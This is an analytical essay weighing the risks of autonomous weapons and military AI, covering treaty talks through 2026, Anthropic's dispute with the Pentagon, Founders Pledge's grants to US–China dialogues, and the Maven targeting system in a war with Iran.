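In the low case, Bogosian's estimate of the lives automation would save is slightly larger than Aguirre's estimate of the deaths it would add, so automation reduces deaths overall. In the middle case, raising the chance of nuclear war from 10% to about 10.016% would be enough to cancel out the lives saved. Bogosian thought a 10% increase was too pessimistic, but he accepted that the risk of nuclear escalation was much more important than some of the direct effects he had counted.

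No one could detect a change of 0.016 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war, and it could as easily be a decrease as an increase. If the weapons lowered the chance by the same amount, because countries retaliate less over lost machines than over dead soldiers, they would save another 650,000 lives. Aguirre chose his 10% to show how much harm a modest increase would do, and did not derive it from anything. His assumption that the risk would rise is more defensible, since he could cite several studies warning about escalation, and Bogosian had conceded in 2019 that the weapons would probably make escalation worse. Bogosian still wanted someone to examine those studies closely, because past speculation about new military technology had often been wrong.

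The death toll is also uncertain. A commenter who had just joined Rethink Priorities, a research organization, pointed out that experts disagree about nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war and starve billions. If the chance of nuclear war were still 10% but the war killed 100 million people, autonomous weapons would have to raise that chance by a relative 6.5%, to 10.65%, to cancel out the lives saved in Bogosian's estimate.

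The calculation also isn't enough for choosing a cause. It compares an army of robots with an army of soldiers, but a donor has to compare work on autonomous weapons with work on misalignment. That requires an estimate of how much of the added danger a campaign could remove, which Aguirre's post doesn't give. Suppose a campaign had a 1% chance of preventing a tenth of the 40 million expected deaths in the middle case. It would save 40,000 lives in expectation, as many as lowering the chance of human extinction by 1 in 200,000 if only people alive today count.

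His proposed ban also fits his best argument poorly. He would first prohibit weapons that target people, but the danger of runaway escalation comes largely from machines that fight other machines. A treaty could remove every anti-personnel drone and still leave two fleets of unmanned ships facing each other in the Pacific. The rules he also suggested on human control might help there, but they would cover weapons that major powers value much more.

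### Does a cheap weapon make a weapon of mass destruction?

Aguirre considered a weapon to be one of mass destruction if one person could use it to kill many people without an army or much other support. Guns and tanks do not qualify, because killing more people with them requires more people to operate them. He thought some small autonomous drones would qualify.

He guessed that mass production might bring the price of a drone down to $100, that delivery might double that, and that half the drones might fail, so each death would cost $400. At this rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He considered the drones about as cost-effective as a nuclear strike on a city and far cheaper to develop. He also thought leaders would be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons, since they would leave the territory intact and could spare some people while killing others.

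Bogosian did not think a mass drone attack was plausible. Three years after *Slaughterbots*, he said, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested they were harder to make or less useful than the film implied. He expected most people in a city to be indoors or to take shelter quickly, and defences to improve along with the drones. He also thought an order for hundreds of thousands of drones would be too large for a terrorist group.

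Aguirre answered that the film was a warning about the future, and that drones already made in Turkey were closer to what it showed than Bogosian supposed. He agreed that terrorists were not the main worry, but said that smaller states could buy or build the weapons and might then pass them on or lose them. He rightly called Bogosian's scenario "highly speculative", but the $400 figure is no less speculative.

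Six years later, Matt Lerner, the head of research at Founders Pledge, wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* that Ukraine's drones could evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, and that they were "almost there" by Aguirre's standard. Aguirre's cost estimate was too low by a factor of 2.5, but it looks reasonable for a forecast about technology that did not yet exist in quantity.

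The $1,000 figure supports his claim about mass destruction much less strongly. According to Scharre, people still piloted most of the drones over Ukraine in late 2025, so killing more soldiers took more pilots, much as with guns. The figure is also an average from a long war against soldiers who had to stay within reach. We can't infer from it the cost of killing 100,000 civilians at once, since the price of each further death would rise as people hid and defenders reacted.

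Money has never been the main obstacle to mass killing. Even at $1,000 per death, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 million, which most governments could afford. A better test would be whether a handful of people could direct a very large attack on a defended population, and the war in Ukraine has not shown whether they could.

Aguirre told a commenter that, at least in the medium term, he expected autonomous weapons to pose a risk of global catastrophe mainly because they could escalate a conflict into nuclear war.

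### Have the weapons been good practice for governing AI?

Aguirre saw many parallels between autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence. Both encourage a race, involve governments and secrecy, and may behave in ways their users did not predict. Either could be dangerous at first through incompetence and later through competence. Yet bodies starting to write AI rules, such as the OECD, tended to leave out military questions to make agreement easier. Aguirre thought this would leave the world unprepared for the worst kind of AI race, in which national power is at stake.

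He believed that autonomous weapons were the easiest issue on which military powers could learn to cooperate. Most AI researchers disliked the weapons, and so did 61% of respondents in one international survey, which the campaign against them had commissioned. Few arms makers were earning money from the kinds he wanted to ban.

Bogosian was not convinced that the skills would carry over. He asked whether anyone had learned much from the treaty banning landmines that would help with general AI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison, and that the world had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology. Bogosian also predicted that autonomous weapons would become harder to regulate as they became more useful in battle. Another commenter observed, and Aguirre agreed, that an arms race can continue even when all sides know they would be better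 off stopping, because each needs some assurance that the others will stop too.

The diplomatic record since then mostly supports Bogosian's prediction. In December 2024, according to the United Nations, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) covers many of Aguirre's worries, including arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, but it contains no ban, and its main practical step was to arrange two days of informal talks in New York. Fifteen countries abstained, including China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the countries that withheld support were investing heavily in military AI.

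The more important talks took place in Geneva, under a convention on conventional weapons with 128 member states. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign for a treaty, reported that 42 states were ready by September 2025 to start negotiating from an existing draft. A year later, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

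In November 2026, the convention's members met for a week to decide what to do next. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and between Thursday and Saturday the majority gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States in the consensus. By half past three on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

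The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's head of disarmament called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty. Max Tegmark, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talk.

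Aguirre might reply that diplomats learn from failure too, and they now have good evidence that a forum where every state has a veto is the wrong place for such a treaty. Løvold concluded that willing states would have to try elsewhere. The landmine treaty came about that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An agreement without them might still save lives, but it would be poor practice for governing general AI, where those countries matter most. And if autonomous weapons were the easiest case, as Aguirre thought, the result is discouraging for general AI.

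### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic tried to hold to a limit on autonomous weapons that governments had not set. Its policy did not allow its AI to kill without a human in the loop, and Founders Pledge says that policy was central to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 27 February to back down on its safeguards. That day he declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a threat to its own systems. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said his company shared Anthropic's red lines.

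Effective altruists followed the quarrel closely. The EA Forum lists 27 posts about autonomous weapons, and at least eight of them concern this dispute, all from the two weeks that ended on 27 February. The post about Hegseth's declaration has 80 points from readers' votes and 23 comments. Aguirre's post, from the older debate, has 106 points and 31 comments, so the dispute attracted attention, but not far more than the older debate did. One writer called the dispute a "live alignment test case" in a title, which suggests that some readers saw it in terms of alignment, the problem they already ranked first. These posts are weak evidence that anyone changed their priorities.

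The dispute does support one of Aguirre's parallels. He expected governments and armies to take an interest in both general AI and weapons, and here a government pressured the maker of a general-purpose model over how the military could use it. The dispute also shows that his remark that companies had little stake in the issue is now outdated.

But a company can only set conditions for its own products. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier, and Anthropic's policy doesn't bind Russia or China. If every American company adopted the same policy but other countries did not, the result would be the one-sided restraint that Bogosian warned about. The dispute also provides no evidence about whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely, which is what Aguirre's calculation depends on.

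## Why did Founders Pledge fund work on military AI but not a ban?

Founders Pledge is a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on giving money away. Its members have pledged more than $10 billion to charity and donated more than $950 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. In May 2022 Christian Ruhl, one of its researchers, published *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, a report for donors worried about autonomous weapons. Ruhl took a position between Aguirre's and Bogosian's. He thought the weapons could help cause a global catastrophe, but that a ban was not the best thing to fund. He recommended research on how military AI might start or widen a war, and confidence-building measures among the countries most likely to use it.

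That advice was reasonable because a treaty needs the agreement of states that do not want one. The evidence that the recommended talks have worked is much weaker.

### How the report connects the weapons to a catastrophe

Ruhl covered early-warning systems and decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to people, as well as autonomous weapons. He treated them all as risk factors, which do their worst damage by making some other disaster more likely.

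Speed matters most in this account, as it did for Scharre. Commanders who are short of time rely more on their own software, which worsens automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI can take over parts of a judgment while a person remains formally in charge, and rejects the common belief that the main danger lies in ever more autonomous machines. An officer who has accepted many good recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

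As armies connect more of these systems, accidents also become harder to foresee, and a rival may mistake one for an attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that weapons which use AI for targeting are unreliable in unfamiliar environments. A war between great powers would be especially unfamiliar because nobody has recent data from one.

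Ruhl also expected military competition to affect AI safety over the long term. Sharkey had raised a similar worry when he doubted that armies racing to build weapons would test them carefully.

### Could a nuclear war be a flash war?

A commenter on the EA Forum doubted that the speed argument applied to nuclear weapons, expecting flash wars only where decisions take longer than the weapons take to strike, as in cyberattacks or short-range fighting. A long-range missile takes perhaps half an hour to arrive, and the country under attack gains little by responding early. Waiting gives both sides a chance to stop if the strike is limited. If the attacker is trying to destroy the country's whole arsenal, the main option is still to retaliate with whatever survives.

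The commenter also thought that the right kind of automation would have prevented some famous scares. With more satellites, the Soviet system might never have reported missiles to Petrov. During the Cuban missile crisis, the crew of a Soviet submarine would not have debated a nuclear attack if they had known that the American charges exploding around them were only signals.

Adding a second, independent sensor can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose one warning system gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. If a second, independent system does so just as often, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years.

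Ruhl accepted that physics limits the speed of a nuclear war, but answered that a flash war elsewhere could make a slower war more likely. Two countries' automated hacking tools might attack each other within seconds, and one might accidentally enter the other country's nuclear command network. The victim could read this as preparation for a first strike. Such an intrusion would also undermine the calculation about sensors, since it might corrupt both warning systems at once.

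Ruhl agreed that AI could give leaders more time and better information. He said this was partly why a ban was probably the wrong way to frame the problem.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a 2022 book chapter from a Cambridge research centre, also thought nuclear command was the greater danger. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They thought drone swarms were unlikely to do this soon, because armies could not make enough of them and existing weapons of mass destruction could kill as many people more cheaply. They worried much more about AI used in, around or against nuclear forces, and described six ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely.

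Their point about production has held up poorly, because Ukraine now makes drones by the million, though people still pilot most of them. Their concern about nuclear command has held up better, and Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the integration of AI into nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

### Neglect inside a famous issue

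"Killer robots" get plenty of attention, but Ruhl thought that most of the help went to one part of the problem. The largest organizations worked mainly on humanitarian harm. Few people studied automation bias or nuclear stability, and funding for that work was even scarcer. A diagram in Founders Pledge's summary of the report divides the issues into "flashy" problems and "boring" but neglected ones.

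The division has become less clear. By 2025 Stop Killer Robots had widened its work from autonomous weapons to targeting and decision-support systems, because it believed that a lack of oversight was already contributing to civilian deaths. Its main aim was still a binding treaty.

Ruhl thought a treaty was less tractable than other work for several reasons. The line between an automated weapon and an autonomous one is blurry, as another forum commenter showed by asking about ship defence guns and landmines. Ruhl replied that the UN debates had been stuck for years on the question "what is autonomy?", and that he cared more about how growing autonomy in many systems could destabilize relations between states. He also wanted to start with the few countries most likely to build and use such systems, possibly in bilateral talks, instead of including every country.

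Confidence-building measures suit that approach because rivals can adopt them without giving up a weapon. Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), points to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to avoid miscalculation between their forces. According to CNAS (2024), a Russian fighter that dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it in 2023 would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Diplomats could add a rule for uncrewed aircraft without first having to define autonomy.

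### What a treaty could do that talks cannot

Supporters of a treaty can answer the objection about definitions with a two-tier proposal, which SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes in its 2026 yearbook. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict all the others. Negotiators would still have to decide which tier each weapon belongs in, but they would not need to ban every automatic gun.

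A treaty might also slow the competition that worried Ruhl. Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* argues that arms races favour speed over safety. A hotline may help two governments survive an accident, but it does not give either a reason to build fewer weapons or test them for longer. A binding limit could provide that reason if each side could check that the other was obeying it, but Founders Pledge notes that capabilities which depend on software are hard to verify from outside.

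The best argument for a treaty is that militias, criminals and repressive governments could all use small drones against civilians. Rules of conduct between the US and Chinese navies would not affect these groups, but a treaty restricting the production and sale of such drones might, even if some major powers stayed out. Founders Pledge's later warnings about killings outside war make its decision not to fund a ban harder to defend.

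Ruhl's conclusion can still hold despite all this, because he was comparing uses of a donor's money. Suppose that a good treaty would reduce the danger 20 times as much as a modest agreement between the United States and China, but that a given grant is 50 times less likely to bring about the treaty than the agreement. The grant would then do 2.5 times as much good if it supported the agreement. Nobody knows the real ratios, though the UN talks of November 2026 did not improve the odds of a treaty.

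### Where the money went

In October 2022 Founders Pledge started a fund for donors who shared these concerns. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) listed autonomous weapons among the dangers the fund would address, along with great power war, nuclear war, advanced AI and pandemics. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, which covers its work in 2024, reports $5.1 million in contributions and $2.1 million in grants to 12 organizations and projects.

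Much of the money Founders Pledge has directed to work on military AI has paid for "track II" dialogues, in which retired officials and outside experts from rival countries meet unofficially and then brief their governments. The table gives the main examples from Founders Pledge's report on such dialogues, its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* and its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page. Some of the grants came from the fund and others from donors Founders Pledge advised.

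| Organizer | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | US–China dialogue on AI | $100,000 |
| Carnegie China | US–China dialogue | $100,000 |
| INHR and a Chinese partner | AI and biological risks | €115,000 |
| Pacific Forum (2023) | US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons | $200,000 |
| Pacific Forum (2025) | US–China–Russia dialogue on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks | $250,000 |
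| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and a UN institute (2026) | AI and nuclear risks | $100,000 |

None of these grants is explicitly about autonomous weapons. The closest is the Brookings dialogue on AI in national security. The fund has also moved towards risks from the most advanced AI models, such as automated hacking. Work on these risks received over $1 million in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

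Small grants can make a large difference to unofficial diplomacy. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give a total of only $1 million to $4 million a year to dialogues involving the United States, so an extra $100,000 would raise that total by 2.5% to 10%. A single session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, partly because important people expect good hotels and business-class flights. Several organizers told Ruhl that participants spoke most frankly over drinks in the evening.

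The dialogues also reach officials in China, where a foreign donor cannot simply pay a think tank to lobby the government. A former American policymaker told Ruhl that in 2020, parts of the Chinese military believed an American attack was imminent, and Chinese officials sent word through unofficial dialogues. The warning reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how such a channel could prevent a war.

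### Did the dialogues lead to the Biden–Xi statement?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi publicly agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lerner writes in Founders Pledge's 2026 review that the same position became US law a few weeks later. He says the organization is proud to have funded the US–China AI dialogues that preceded these steps, and he credits the agreement to years of patient work.

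The dialogues may have helped. Founders Pledge's report on track II diplomacy says that the dialogue Brookings runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing helped both sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy". The dialogue continued alongside official talks on AI, so its participants had a way to reach the people who prepared the statement.

But Lerner does not show that anyone used that route. The Brookings dialogue began in 2019, three years before the fund existed, so it might well have continued without the grant. The United States had already promised to keep a person in control of nuclear launch in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the new element was mainly China's agreement. Founders Pledge's account of 2024 lists the revival of in-person nuclear talks among its achievements but does not mention the statement.

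Ruhl had warned against this kind of inference, writing that self-promotion makes many claims about unofficial diplomacy hard to judge. One study found that official mediation was 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it, but he called this weak evidence because the conflicts that attract both kinds of talks may differ from the rest. By his standard, Founders Pledge can say that it supported one of several conversations that might have contributed.

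A grant could be worthwhile even if nobody can ever prove its effect. The middle figures from Bogosian's exchange with Aguirre are a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills 4 billion people, or 400 million expected deaths. If a $200,000 dialogue lowered that chance by one part in a million, it would save 400 lives in expectation, at $500 each. But Ruhl mentions that participants might also exaggerate their country's military capabilities and so make the competition worse.

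The statement covers only the decision to launch, so a president who approves a launch because faulty software has reported an attack would still formally be in control.

### How have the predictions held up?

Lerner's review begins with a forecast that the 2022 report had cited from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. The question was whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, and it resolved "no" in January 2025. Lerner calls the result close, because "slaughterbots" regularly appear on Ukraine's battlefields and early reports describe a drone that locks onto a soldier's face before firing. But "slaughterbots" is used loosely here, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, from spring 2026, says that fully autonomous AI weapons were not yet in use.

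The forecast that most concerned Lerner was a 75% chance that lethal autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035. This is a serious warning about terrorism and crime, but 50 deaths is far short of a global catastrophe, for which Maas and colleagues used a threshold of 1 million. Killing outside military conflict is also the kind that dialogues between great powers are least likely to prevent.

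Lerner also cites the American military's announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, which he took as a sign that the weapons had become a permanent part of war. The new command shows that the Pentagon expects to rely on autonomy, but not how much freedom the weapons will have to choose their own targets.

Lerner also suggested that the report's prediction of catastrophically fast decisions may already have come true in the American war on Iran. The software at issue was Maven, a decision-support system that reportedly used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

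According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Center for AI Safety reports that Maven has let 20 people do targeting work that used to take 2,000. With 1,000 targets in a day, 2,000 people could spend up to 48 person-hours on each, while 20 people could spend less than half a person-hour. The two figures come from different settings, so this calculation does not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran.

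One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

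If investigators confirm the reports about reliance on AI, Minab will be a tragic example of the automation bias that Ruhl described. But outdated intelligence can kill people without AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps. What happened in Iran supports Ruhl's decision to study decision-support systems, which a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not have covered. But it was also the kind of humanitarian disaster that he thought already had enough campaigners, and a US–China hotline would not have prevented it.
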